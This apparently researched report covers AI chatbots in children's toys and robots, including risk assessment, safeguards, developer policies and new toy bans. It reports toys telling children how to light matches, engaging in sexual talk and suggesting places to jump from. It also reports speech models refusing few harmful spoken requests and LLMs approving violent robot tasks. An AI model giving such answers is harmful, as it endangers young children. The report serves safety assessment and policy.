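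When Weidinger and colleagues surveyed safety evaluations in October 2023, about three-quarters covered text output. They found four public evaluations of audio and none of video. They suggest transcribing speech as a first step so that testers can reuse their text tests, but warn that a transcript loses tone of voice.

### A British standard for robots

BS 8611 is a British standard that extends risk assessment for robots beyond physical injury. *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) quotes definitions from the standard's 2016 edition. An ethical harm is "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being", and an ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm. Ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. That edition lists 20 hazards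 and risks, including deception, addiction and anthropomorphism.

BSI, the British standards body, replaced that edition with a new one on 27 March 2023. According to BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), the revision updated one table and two clauses to help users identify ethical risks, so the definitions are probably unchanged. The current text still treats ethical hazards as broader than physical ones and includes psychological and social hazards. It provides guidance for designers and managers, while other standards cover physical safety features.

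Winfield and colleagues tried the 2016 edition on an imaginary talking bear called RoboTed, which has a chatbot, cameras for eyes and a mode that lets parents listen and speak through it. They rated these risks, among others:

| Hazard | What could happen | Risk | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | The child believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | Avoid language that suggests feelings |
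| Overtrust by the child | She can't tell whether her parents are listening | High | Use the parents' own voices when they are |
| Overtrust by parents | They rely on the bear to mind the child | High | Remove the childminding mode |
| No record of events | Nobody can investigate an accident | High | Store a log inside the bear |

A content classifier would miss most of these, because they don't depend on any forbidden sentence. Parents could also use the log to find out what a toy had said before an injury.

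But the assessment doesn't list a dangerous answer from RoboTed's chatbot as a hazard. A toy company therefore needs to check what the chatbot says as well as the product.

### The match answer and one four-year-old

An assessor can compare the device's effect on belief with its effect on supervision by putting numbers into the harm formula. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) uses a similar method. It made the main steps of the European Commission's earlier guidelines binding, and it limits a harm scenario to five steps.

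Suppose a four-year-old hears the same match answer either from a tablet with a parent beside her or from a talking toy bear in her bedroom. The numbers in this table are all assumptions, because nobody has measured them for a talking bear.

| Assumption | Tablet beside a parent | Bear in a bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| She understands the answer | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| She believes it, having understood it | 0.5 | 0.65 |
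| She tries to light a match, having believed it | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No adult stops her in time | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Average severity if nobody stops her | 1 | 1 |

The severity of 1 is just a unit, the average harm done when a child tries this and nobody stops her. Multiplying each column gives:

Tablet: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.008

Bear: 0.8 × 0.65 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.0312

The expected harm is 3.9 times as high with the bear. Three of the assumptions are the same in both columns and cancel out, so the whole difference comes from belief and supervision:

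(0.65 ÷ 0.5) × (0.6 ÷ 0.2) = 1.3 × 3 = 3.9

The chance that an adult steps in falls from 0.8 with the tablet to 0.4 with the bear, so the chance that nobody does triples, from 0.2 to 0.6. The expected harm depends on the chance that nobody steps in, so it would be three times as high even if the child believed the bear no more than the tablet.

### How much of the increase is due to the bear?

The tablet and the bear are in different places, so the 3.9 combines a form effect with a setting effect. Changing one thing at a time separates them:

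| | Parent beside her | Alone in her bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| Tablet | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| Bear | 0.0104 | 0.0312 |

Replacing the tablet with the bear raises the expected harm by 30% in either place, and moving to the bedroom triples it with either device. The bear's share of the total increase depends on which change comes first. It is about 10% if the bear replaces the tablet while the child is still with her parent, and 31% if the child is already in her bedroom.

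The comparison also somewhat overstates the bear's relative harm, since children also take tablets to their bedrooms and bears to the kitchen. If the child is alone for 60% of her conversations with the bear and 30% of those with the tablet, the average chance that nobody stops her is 0.44 with the bear and 0.32 with the tablet. Combined with the difference in belief, this makes the bear about 1.8 times as harmful as the tablet, rather than 3.9 times.

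Someone studying the psychology of trust should keep the room the same and report only the 30%. A product assessor should also count the extra time children spend alone with the bear, because children foreseeably take teddy bears to bed and parents may feel less need to watch a toy than a tablet. Separating the two effects still helps in choosing a remedy, since on these numbers a bear that talked only when a parent was nearby would prevent more harm than a less cuddly one.

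The European Commission's risk grid gives a similar result. Suppose each device gives the match answer once in its lifetime, and half of the attempts that nobody stops end in a burn that needs a hospital visit but not a stay. The probability of such a burn is 0.4% for the tablet beside a parent and 1.56% for the bear in the bedroom. On this grid, the first is a high risk and the second is serious, the top grade, because the boundary between them for this kind of injury is 1%. The tablet alone with the child would also be serious, at 1.2%, and the bear beside a parent would be high, at 0.52%. If only a quarter of the attempts ended in a burn, all four cases would be high.

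### Changing the assumptions

In its older guidelines, the European Commission recommends a sensitivity analysis, in which the assessor tries a lower and a higher value for each assumption. The next table does this for the bear's effect on belief and supervision. Each figure is the expected harm from the bear divided by the expected harm from the tablet beside a parent.

| Chance that the child believes the bear | Adult steps in 80% of the time | 60% | 40% |
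|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (less than the tablet) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 (the same) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.65 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 1.0 (certain) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

The increase in belief from 0.5 to 0.65 is a fairly generous assumption, close to the largest average effect on adults' acceptance that is consistent with the 2025 preprint on physical robots. Even if every child believed the bear, the harm would at most double, because half of the children already believe the tablet. If 90% believed the tablet, the bear could increase the harm by at most 11%. Supervision can make a larger difference in this example because the parent beside the tablet prevents most of the harm.

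The ratio could also change if the values assumed to be the same for both devices actually differ. Families often keep matches in the kitchen, so a child in her bedroom may be less likely to find any. If this halved the chance that she tries to light one, the ratio would fall from 3.9 to 1.95. But a fire near bedding may be worse than one in a kitchen with an adult present. If this doubled the average severity, the ratio would rise from 3.9 to 7.8.

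Kumma's warning could even reverse the effect of form. The child might take "Matches are for grown-ups" more seriously from the bear. If this halved the chance that she tries, the bear would cause 0.65 times as much harm as the tablet in the same room, even though it is more convincing.

Accident records can't yet replace these guesses, because AI toys are too new to have many.

### Which harms depend on the device?

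The match answer is only one kind of harmful output. This table sorts several kinds by how much the device's form is likely to matter. The ratings are judgements based on the harm formula and limited evidence, since no experiment has compared all of these harms.

| Output | What the device could change | Importance of form |
|---|---|---|
| Expert instructions, such as for making a weapon | How easily the user can keep and follow them | Low, and text may be worse |
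| Simple dangerous instructions, such as for lighting a match | Whether a child who can't read understands and tries them | Moderate for young children |
| Sexual or frightening talk | How upsetting it is | Unclear |
| Questions about private matters | How much the listener reveals | Potentially high |
| Advice and persuasion | Whether the listener believes and acts | Potentially high |
| False reassurance | Whether the listener gets help | Potentially high |

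Someone who wants to make a nerve agent needs exact quantities, temperatures and the order of the steps, which are easier to copy and check in writing. They don't need a friendly voice to encourage them. Spoken instructions might help while their hands are occupied, but a teddy bear's voice would help no more than any other device's. For this kind of information, companies can reasonably apply the same strict rule to every device.

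Advice is different because the listener often hasn't decided what to do. Andriella and colleagues cite a healthcare experiment in which people followed a physical robot's instructions more than a tablet's and reported trusting the robot more. Other experiments they cite found no difference in trust. Persuasion can also depend on the medium. Weidinger and colleagues mention research in which people believed false information more readily from video than from text.

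False reassurance may be the easiest harm for a content classifier to miss. Imagine that a child swallows a button battery and tells her toy bear that her tummy hurts. The bear says that tummy aches usually go away and suggests a story. The reply looks safe, but Murray and colleagues point out that a swallowed button battery can kill. The danger is that the child won't fetch an adult, and a bear that has often comforted her could plausibly make this more likely, though no one has tested whether it does.

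Privacy depends on the hardware as well as the child's trust. One toy that Murray and colleagues tested listened all the time and surprised them by joining a nearby conversation. Another recorded only while someone held down a button. Two such toys could say exactly the same words while collecting very different amounts of a family's private conversation.

### Does age explain everything?

One objection to counting the device is that a four-year-old is vulnerable whatever she is talking to. On this view, regulators should protect young children on every device and ignore its physical form. The worked example doesn't refute this, because supervision depends on the setting rather than the device, and the 30% increase in belief is only an assumption.

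Older children tend to rely on machines more for facts but see them less as social beings, so age doesn't simply make people more or less trusting. According to *Honest machines*, young children also respond more strongly to humanlike features. In one experiment it cites, preschoolers copied obviously pointless actions from a Nao robot much as they copy them from people. If a device's features affect some ages more than others, an assessor who knows only the child's age will miss part of the risk. The review warns, though, that some differences between age groups may exist because today's children have grown up with talking machines.

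A device's form also affects how old its users are. A chatbot in a teddy bear will attract younger children than the same chatbot in a spreadsheet program. The European Commission's older guidelines give the example of a lamp sold in a toy shop, which assessors should also examine for the risk it poses when a child uses it. Strictly, this is an effect of the audience rather than the form, but the manufacturer can foresee it and is responsible for choosing the shape.

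### Can rules about form be predictable?

Companies have good reason to prefer rules about content, because they can test a product against a list of forbidden topics before selling it, but whether it is "too trustworthy" is a matter of opinion. The European Commission's older guidelines state that assessors may reach different conclusions about the same product and should document each step so that others can find where they disagree.

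Content labels aren't entirely predictable either. Kempermann and colleagues got different scores for identical replies when they told the judge about the user. Product regulators have also written fairly clear rules about physical form. Under European toy rules, for example, small parts of a toy for children under three must not fit entirely inside a cylinder of a set size, and an inspector can check this without knowing how toddlers think.

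Appearance can matter in the same way. In 2026 the CPSC, the US product-safety regulator, told people to stop using a cigarette lighter that looked like five stacked dice. The seller hadn't shown that it was child-resistant. US rules require child resistance for novelty lighters as well as cheap disposable ones, and a lighter counts as a novelty if it resembles something that appeals to children under five. A child is more likely to pick up a lighter that looks like a toy, even though its flame is no hotter than any other lighter's.

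Rules for talking devices could use similar features that an inspector can observe, such as whether the product looks like a toy, speaks without being spoken to, says it loves the user, or works when no adult has switched it on. A company could check all of these before putting the product on sale. Some content limits, such as a ban on explicit sexual talk, should still apply to every children's product without a risk calculation.

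### Counting the benefits

If a bear makes bad advice more convincing, it should make good advice more convincing too. A child might brush her teeth because her bear suggests it. Andriella and colleagues argue that a robot's body can magnify benefits as well as harms. An assessment that counted only the harms would be biased against any device whose advice people tend to follow.

The formula can include both. Let G be the expected benefit of a device's good answers and H the expected harm of its bad ones, both for the tablet beside a parent. If the bear raises belief in every answer by 30% and changes nothing else, the net benefit is:

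1.3G − 1.3H = 1.3 × (G − H)

If putting a chatbot in a bear raises belief in its good and bad answers equally, a chatbot that does more good than harm on a tablet would do even more net good in the bear. Greater trust alone couldn't make it do more harm than good.

Taking the bear to the bedroom changes this. An absent parent can't prevent a burn, but the child can still learn a correct fact about the moon. The net benefit becomes 1.3G − 3.9H, and the bear in the bedroom is better than the tablet beside a parent only if:

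1.3G − 3.9H > G − H, so G > 9.7H

The benefits would have to be almost ten times as large as the harms. A carefully designed toy might meet that threshold, since most of a child's questions are harmless. The threshold would be higher if parents also added to the benefits, for example by explaining an answer, and lower if the child would otherwise have had nobody to ask.

However, European law doesn't let a manufacturer simply subtract benefits from harms. A safe product may present "only the minimum risks compatible with the product's use", so better vocabulary wouldn't excuse burns that the company could have prevented. Under the same regulation, a product isn't dangerous merely because a safer one exists, so evidence that a tablet is safer wouldn't be enough to classify the bear as dangerous.

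### Devices that nobody foresaw

A company that trains a language model can't predict every lamp, doll or fridge that someone will build it into. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge this problem for general-purpose systems and suggest that developers imagine possible uses, starting with the riskiest, and work through the steps a user might take in each. A talking toy for small children is an obvious use to consider early. Developers would still have to monitor how people use the model after release, because imagining uses can't replace testing real ones.

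The company that trains the model doesn't have to do the whole assessment. Weidinger and colleagues give it the main responsibility for testing capabilities, and think the company building the product is best placed to test how people interact with it. Governments and other outside groups can study the wider effects. FoloToy knew it was selling a toy bear, though Mistral may not have foreseen Kumma. In the European Union, the manufacturer already has to carry out an internal risk analysis before it puts a product on the market.

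This division of work is harder to maintain when owners can change the model after the sale. Testing Kumma with its default model, for example, wouldn't have covered the match answer. FoloToy would have had to test every model it offered in the bear and repeat the tests after every major update. If that was too expensive, it could have offered fewer models.

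## Do safety rules written for text chatbots work on devices?

Most safety rules written for text chatbots work poorly for a child who can't read, because they rely on someone reading a notice, following a link or giving their true age. A toy company can replace them with safeguards that suit a small child, and the Kumma bear did better in tests a year after its failure. But the model's developer, the toy company and the shop each control only part of what happens. Rules about what a model says are also not enough once it moves a robot's arm.

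### Seven safeguards on a toy

Companies that run text chatbots use a fairly standard set of safeguards. This table shows what happens to each one when the user is a four-year-old with a talking bear. The last column lists suggestions, but nobody seems to have tested most of them on toys.

| Safeguard in a text chatbot | What happens on the toy | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Age limit in the terms of use | A parent accepts the terms and the child uses the toy | Treat every user as a small child |
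| Notice that the speaker is an AI | The child can't read it and may not understand it aloud | Simple spoken explanations, and no claims to have feelings |
| Break reminder | Short play sessions may never trigger it | A daily limit that ends the conversation |
| Link to a crisis line | The child can't use it | "Go and tell a grown-up", and an alert to a parent |
| Caveat before risky steps | The child may miss or ignore it | Leave out the steps |
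| Transcript | Only the parents can read it | Short summaries, with old records deleted |
| Filter tuned to adult typing | Misheard words get past it or set it off | Tests with recordings of children |

An age limit in the terms of use applies to whoever opens the account. Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026) describes a plush bunny listed for ages three and up that connected to ChatGPT, whose terms require users to be at least 13. A parent setting up the bunny would meet that requirement, and a toddler could then talk to it.

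California requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. Children rarely mistake a toy for a human, but a four-year-old may well think her teddy bear loves her, and "I am an AI" won't correct that if she doesn't know what an AI is. A familiar voice could confuse her further. Mortimer describes a plush bunny that came with "voice cloning" so that it could speak in a parent's voice.

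According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the same California law requires a break reminder at least every three hours for users known to be minors. A child who talks to her toy bear for 20 minutes, nine times a day, reaches three hours in total but might never hear a reminder. A timer that ends the conversation would work better because it doesn't depend on her agreeing to stop.

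Crisis referrals are harder to adapt. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a plush toy marketed for children as young as three. When a BBC reporter asked it to define "sexual", it apparently misheard her and replied, "I can't help with killing you." It told her to call the emergency services and move away from anything she could use to hurt herself. A text chatbot might give roughly the same advice to an adult in danger, but a three-year-old could do little with it and could be frightened by it.

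A toy could send an alert to a parent's phone instead. Klein (2026), in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*, reports that a possible sign of self-harm went unflagged in Common Sense Media's toy tests. But speech recognition makes mistakes, so some alerts would be false. If a child makes 100 remarks a day and the software mishears one in 1,000 as a sign of crisis, her parents would get a false alarm about every ten days. After a few months, they might stop checking the alerts.

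Caveats suit adults, who can read a warning and decide for themselves. The stuffed panda in PIRG's 2026 tests began its match instructions with "Lighting a match is simple, but it's important to do it safely", Daily Voice reports. Kumma had at least said that matches were for grown-ups, whereas the panda's caveat was worded for someone about to strike one. No caveat could make suitable for a child another answer that Klein quotes, in which a toy suggested "Your roof or a window" as places to jump from, then added a reminder to be safe.

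Transcripts give parents the best chance of finding out what a toy has said, but an hour of talk at 150 words a minute comes to 9,000 words, which takes nearly 40 minutes to read. The software may also transcribe the child's words incorrectly. A parent reading the BBC toy's conversation might have concluded that a child had talked about killing.

Stored conversations can also leak. In January 2026 the toy company Bondu left about 50,000 records of conversations with its toys openly accessible, according to the Russian news report *Изнасилования, массовые казни и возрастной ценз от трех лет* (Antipov, 2026). Deleting transcripts after a week would reduce that danger and still let parents check recent conversations.

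Filters have trouble with children's speech for two reasons. A four-year-old may ask how to "make the fire stick go", which a filter looking for phrases adults use could miss, though current language models are good at interpreting odd wording. Speech-recognition software may also transcribe her words incorrectly, and the filter then checks the incorrect transcript.

A device can have safeguards that don't require anyone to read during play. Giella reports that PIRG's researchers noted that parents can turn off Miko 3's chatbot entirely. But such settings can fail. The Ropet, a robotic pet, took photos of a researcher while its "Minor Mode" was on, although the company says this mode prevents new photos.

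These safeguards don't work perfectly on a screen either. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, whose users can read and type, and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). So some of the failures in toys probably come from the chatbot and would remain if a child used it on a tablet.

### Does safety training carry over to speech?

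Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and much of this training uses text. Whether a model in a talking toy still refuses them depends partly on how the toy processes sound. If software first turns speech into text, the model gets the kind of input it was trained on, but not the child's tone of voice. A model that takes in sound directly could respond to a child's crying, but its developer has to make sure it still refuses spoken requests that it would refuse in writing.

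Chen, Yue and colleagues compared the two designs in *VoiceBench* (2024), using computer-generated voices to read out harmful requests. A system that transcribed the speech and passed the text to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, refused about 98% of the requests. LLaMA-Omni, a speech model built on the same model, refused about 11%.

The extra training that taught LLaMA-Omni to answer speech probably weakened its refusals. This isn't inevitable, because OpenAI's GPT-4o also took in sound directly and refused nearly all the requests.

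*Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models that accept sound. The openly available ones gave harmful answers to 69% of harmful spoken questions on average. Those models are now old, and OpenAI's newer voice model scored much better than its predecessor on spoken requests for illicit help. The older results still give a toy company good reason to test a speech model, especially a small, cheap one, by speaking to it.

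These results don't show what happens with a mumbling four-year-old, because the tests used clear, computer-generated voices and obviously harmful requests. Most chatbots would rightly answer an adult's question about matches, so a model can be very good at refusing harmful requests and still give that answer to a child.

### What developers tell their models about the listener

A model can avoid this mistake only if it has some information about who is listening. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how they want their models to behave, and these cover the audience to some extent.

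OpenAI's Model Spec gives guidance for spoken conversations, such as keeping replies short and handling interruptions well. This guidance is mostly about style and doesn't cover what is safe to explain aloud to someone who can't read. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 that put their safety ahead of other goals. It didn't add any for younger children, whom it doesn't allow to use ChatGPT.

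Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude is more general. Anthropic asks Claude to consider what kind of product it is probably running in and who is probably using it. If there are signs that the user is a minor, Claude should give age-appropriate answers, but it shouldn't guess someone's age from weak evidence. Anthropic also suggests imagining everyone who could plausibly send a message and choosing the reply that would be best for the whole group.

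For the match question, that exercise suggests that a general chatbot should explain, while a toy bear for three-year-olds should send the child to a grown-up. But the question is worded the same in both cases, so Claude would need to know that it was speaking through the bear.

Neither document has a separate set of rules for toys, so the toy company has to describe the listener in its instructions to the model. "You are a cheerful bear called Kumma" is not enough, because adults buy novelty bears too. The company could add one sentence saying that the listener is about three, can't read and may be alone, though a model can drift from its instructions in a long conversation.

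Anthropic also sets some protections that a company using Claude can't switch off. For example, Claude should give basic safety information or refer people to emergency services when a life is at risk. If a child told a Claude-powered bear that she had swallowed a battery, the company's instruction to stay cheerful shouldn't stop Claude from treating it as an emergency. But Claude would have to refer her to help in a way she could follow, such as telling her to shout for her father.

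### Who is responsible for what?

The developer trains the model, sets the terms for using it, and can cut off a customer that breaks them. The toy company chooses the model, writes its instructions, and decides when the microphone is on and what parents can see. The retailer decides whether to sell the toy.

R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich of PIRG signed up for developer access, which lets a company build products on a model, and tried to make a chatbot that acted like a children's teddy bear. They report the test in *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys* (March 2026). Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, and NBC News, in *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, describe the results.

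| Developer | Minimum age for its own chatbot | Products for children made by other companies | Questions at sign-up | Did PIRG build a bear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | Allowed if the company protects minors | None of substance | Yes |
| Anthropic | 18 | Allowed with extra safeguards | Intended use, and whether the product was for minors | Yes |
| Google | Not covered | Forbidden | None of substance | Yes |

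Each bear took less than 15 minutes. Meta and xAI, which also bar users under 13 from their own chatbots, asked no substantive questions either.

The three developers have quite different rules, but PIRG could build a bear under all of them. Google's ban is the strictest, yet PIRG found at least five AI toys online whose sellers claimed to use Google's Gemini models. Some of those claims may be false, since a famous name helps sell a toy. Anthropic's question didn't stop PIRG from building a bear, though a test bear that never reaches a child doesn't necessarily break Anthropic's rules.

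OpenAI has said that toy companies are responsible for keeping minors safe. It also told PIRG that it uses programs called classifiers to look for harmful use and acts against developers who break its rules. Cross objects that it makes no sense to bar children from a chatbot and then let "anyone with a credit card" build a children's product on the same technology. PIRG's president, Park (2026), describes this in a letter to supporters as outsourcing safety to "third-party companies we know nothing about".

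OpenAI has a point, since its classifiers may receive only an ordinary question about matches, with no sign that a three-year-old asked it. But the developer can hand over responsibility only to a company it can identify. The BBC asked the seller, industry insiders and possible manufacturers, but could not find out who made the toy that misheard its reporter, and nobody could explain or correct the toy's reply.

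Asking every new customer whether a product is for children would take little effort and would give the developer a list of companies to check, which Cross says she would want. Dishonest companies could lie, or they could avoid the question by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers without an account that a developer could suspend.

Retailers can stop selling an AI toy without knowing which model is inside it. Walmart told Giella that it blocks AI toys for children that don't meet its certification requirements. Verghese (2026) reports in *Breaking News*, a post by the advocacy group Fairplay, that Amazon now requires advance approval and that eBay removed children's AI toys on 4 December 2026.

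But sellers can list a toy again after Amazon removes it. The campaign group Alliance 4 Children told the Guardian that one plush bunny was back under a different seller's name within 48 hours after Amazon took it down. Bot Mutiny reports that Amazon then removed the second listing too. Antipov points out that removing a listing isn't a recall, so it doesn't affect toys that families already own. The developer and the toy company can still affect those toys, because both can change or cut off the model on a remote server.

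### Kumma's suspension and return

The Kumma case shows these powers in use. PIRG published its findings in mid-November 2025. Within a week, FoloToy had withdrawn the bear and its other AI toys and begun a safety audit, its chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN (CP24, 2025). OpenAI suspended FoloToy "for violating our policies", OPB reports.

OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy could stop the bear's sexual talk, but not its answer about matches, which came from Mistral's model. Owners could choose another model on FoloToy's web page, so the bear could still talk after FoloToy lost access to one developer's models.

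Kumma was on sale again before the end of November, as AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* confirms. The web page now offered two versions of GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's newest model, and Futurism concluded that the suspension seemed to be over. But when PIRG asked about this for its March 2026 report, OpenAI said FoloToy's access was still revoked.

Both statements could be true. FoloToy might have been advertising a model it didn't have, or using one of OpenAI's open-weight models under a misleading name. It might also have opened a new account, which PIRG's sign-up test suggests would have been easy. OpenAI didn't explain, so parents who bought the bear that winter couldn't be sure which company's model it used.

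When PIRG retested Kumma a year after its first tests, the device cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. According to The National (2025), PIRG had already noted that FoloToy changed the device after its audit. FoloToy could have switched to a better model, rewritten the instructions, added a filter or done all three, and the test results can't show which changes helped.

FoloToy also knew what PIRG had asked the first time. A company can block questions about knives and kink without making its toy safer in general. Testers could check for this by asking new questions each year, including some in a small child's words.

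Even so, the result is encouraging, because FoloToy seems to have fixed a serious fault without making the bear less cuddly. This suggests that a toy can have a persuasive body without giving dangerous answers. A software update can also fix bears that children already own, whereas a toy with loose eyes has to go back to the shop. Alilo could have fixed its bunny the same way, but the bunny failed again in 2026.

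Updates can also make a toy worse. Pendley (2026) warns in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* that the bear a parent buys in November may be different by February. A retailer that approves toys in advance should therefore ask for new test results after each update.

### When a model moves a body

All these safeguards deal with harmful speech, but a robot can also hurt someone by moving. That danger is hard to judge from a model's words. "Put the cup on the table" is a harmless sentence, but a robot that does so can scald a toddler if the cup is full of hot tea and she is reaching for it. Conversely, a robot with no arms can explain how to light a match but can't light one.

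Google DeepMind had to write different rules for AutoRT, a system it described in 2024 that used language models to choose tasks for a group of robots. The researchers told the models not to pick tasks that involved people, animals or sharp objects. They also included rules based on the robot's body. For example, it had only one arm, so it couldn't do tasks that needed two.

The robots had safeguards that didn't depend on the language models following these rules. They stopped automatically if the force on their joints passed a limit, and a human supervisor with an off switch kept them in sight. A talking toy has no equivalent of the force limit, because no sensor can measure how dangerous a sentence is.

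Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind then built the ASIMOV benchmark, a large set of tests of whether a model recognises dangerous situations and actions (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, 2025). They created the situations from hospital injury reports and images of real places, so the tests include ordinary household accidents as well as deliberate violence.

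The researchers also had a model write rules for robots and then amend any that were too broad. For example, a ban on touching knives would prevent a robot from chopping carrots, so the rule needs an exception for cooking. With the best set of rules, the model's judgements matched human ones 84.3% of the time, more than with no rules or with rules that people had written.

That still leaves disagreement in nearly one case in six. The benchmark concentrates on dangerous situations, so a robot at home wouldn't make mistakes that often. But judging a described scene is easier than noticing a child's hand in time to stop.

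Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) found worse problems in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*. They asked several language models whether various tasks were acceptable for a robot to carry out, and the models accepted some that were violent or illegal, including taking away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane. In other tests, models gave discriminatory answers, such as labelling people who can't speak as untrustworthy.

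The models gave written answers rather than controlling a robot, so a real robot's other safety systems might have prevented some of the harm. The models are also old. But the mobility-aid example shows why a filter for chatbots can fail on a robot. "Take the stick from the man by the door" contains no alarming words and is harmless as text, but the man may fall if a robot does it.

Refusal can also work differently on a device. A chatbot that is unsure can decline to answer, and a toy can tell a child to ask her mother. A robot helping someone out of a bath can't just stop halfway, so its designers have to decide beforehand how it should put the person down safely.

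## How does the law treat the same chatbot in an app and in a toy?

California and New York have passed bans on toys that contain a companion chatbot, but companies may still offer the same chatbot to the same child in an app, with restrictions. Most of the reasons lawmakers gave for singling out toys concern children's age or a lack of safety standards, and would apply just as well to a chatbot on a tablet. The European Union and China have restricted some of the same chatbot behaviour without banning the toys.

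### Legal on a tablet, illegal in a bear

California law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that talks in ordinary language, adapts its humanlike replies to the user and can meet the user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. The definition covers more than romance apps. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026) points out that ChatGPT and Gemini can also qualify, because they use emotional language and can recall earlier chats.

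The state's first law on these chatbots, SB 243, lets companies run them under certain rules. The governor approved it on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025). A company must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express thoughts of either to a crisis service. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexual images.

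SB 867, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, uses the same definition of a companion chatbot but bans making or selling toys that include one. The law defines a toy as a "physical product designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16. A cartoon bear on a tablet isn't a physical product, so it remains legal even if it says the same words in the same voice as a toy bear. The ban starts on 1 January 2027 and ends on 1 January 2031.

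On the same day, the governor signed stricter rules for apps in *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026). California named the law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. From July 2027, a company must either determine its users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, a child can chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot can't use earlier conversations in later ones. Only a parent can change these settings. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to have emotions, discouraging breaks or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

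A child who talks in short sessions might never get SB 243's break reminder, but under SB 1119 the chatbot would stop after six 20-minute chats in a day. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported SB 1119.

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors. The deletion seems to take effect in January 2027, six months before most of the new duties begin. If so, the operator of a chatbot app will have fewer legal duties towards children in early 2027 than it has now, just as the same chatbot becomes illegal in a toy.

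Families can keep the toys they already own, because SB 867 covers only manufacture, sale and similar dealings. SB 1119 applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California, so it seems to cover the chatbot inside a toy bear that a child already owns. If so, the company behind the bear would have to limit the bear's conversations too.

### Why some speakers are exempt

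California's definition of a companion chatbot exempts a stand-alone speaker that works as a voice-activated assistant, provided that it doesn't sustain a relationship across conversations and isn't likely to produce replies that stir the user's emotions. A speaker that sets timers and reads out the weather would be exempt. If a new version remembered that a child was being bullied and asked about it the next day, the speaker would probably lose its exemption.

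Without the exemption, the speaker would still be legal, but it would have to follow the rules for companion chatbots. The ban would apply only if the speaker were also a toy. Two devices could therefore run identical software, and California would ban the one that a company had designed or marketed for play.

The exemption depends on how the device behaves over time, which has little to do with whether any single answer is dangerous. The Amazon Echo that suggested touching a penny to a half-inserted plug would probably have been exempt, because it was reading from a web page rather than maintaining a relationship with the user.

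The same gap exists for toys. A toy bear that answered questions about matches but had no personality and forgot each conversation might fall outside the definition of a companion chatbot, and so outside the ban. Without a memory, the bear could be less likely to form an attachment with a child, but its instructions for lighting a match would be just as dangerous.

### New York's narrower ban

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's ban on 24 November 2026, and it takes effect on 22 February 2027, after the Christmas season. The ban comes from bill S9408A, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

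The ban covers toys for children aged 12 or younger that contain an "AI companion". GeekRadar's *New York’s chatbot toy ban starts in February* (2026) explains that New York defines this as a system designed to simulate a lasting humanlike relationship, with three features together:

- It remembers earlier conversations and preferences, and uses them to personalise later ones.
- It asks questions about feelings that go beyond what the user asked for.
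- It keeps up a continuing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

GeekRadar gives the example of two bears that answer a child's question about dinosaurs in the same words. One plays a recorded answer, while the other remembers the child's favourite dinosaur and the next day brings up something she was worried about. The second bear is much closer to New York's definition, although both have the same body and gave the same answer.

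A manufacturer might avoid the ban by removing one of the three features. Unprompted questions about feelings are probably the easiest to remove, since a company can instruct the model not to ask them. The bear could still remember the child and talk about her family whenever she raised the subject.

| | California (SB 867) | New York (S9408A) |
|---|---|---|
| Toys covered | Physical products for play by children under 16 | Toys for children aged 12 or younger |
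| Chatbots covered | Those that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Those with memory, unprompted emotional questions and continuing personal dialogue |
| Period | 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031 | Five years from 22 February 2027 |
| Who can sue | Someone who has suffered an injury | The attorney general, without having to prove an injury |
| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $15,000 a day for each violation |

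The difference in enforcement could matter more than the difference in age. In California, a person who sues must show that the violation injured them, though paying for an illegal toy might be enough. A parent who never hears what a toy bear says may have no reason to sue. New York's attorney general can act before any child is hurt.

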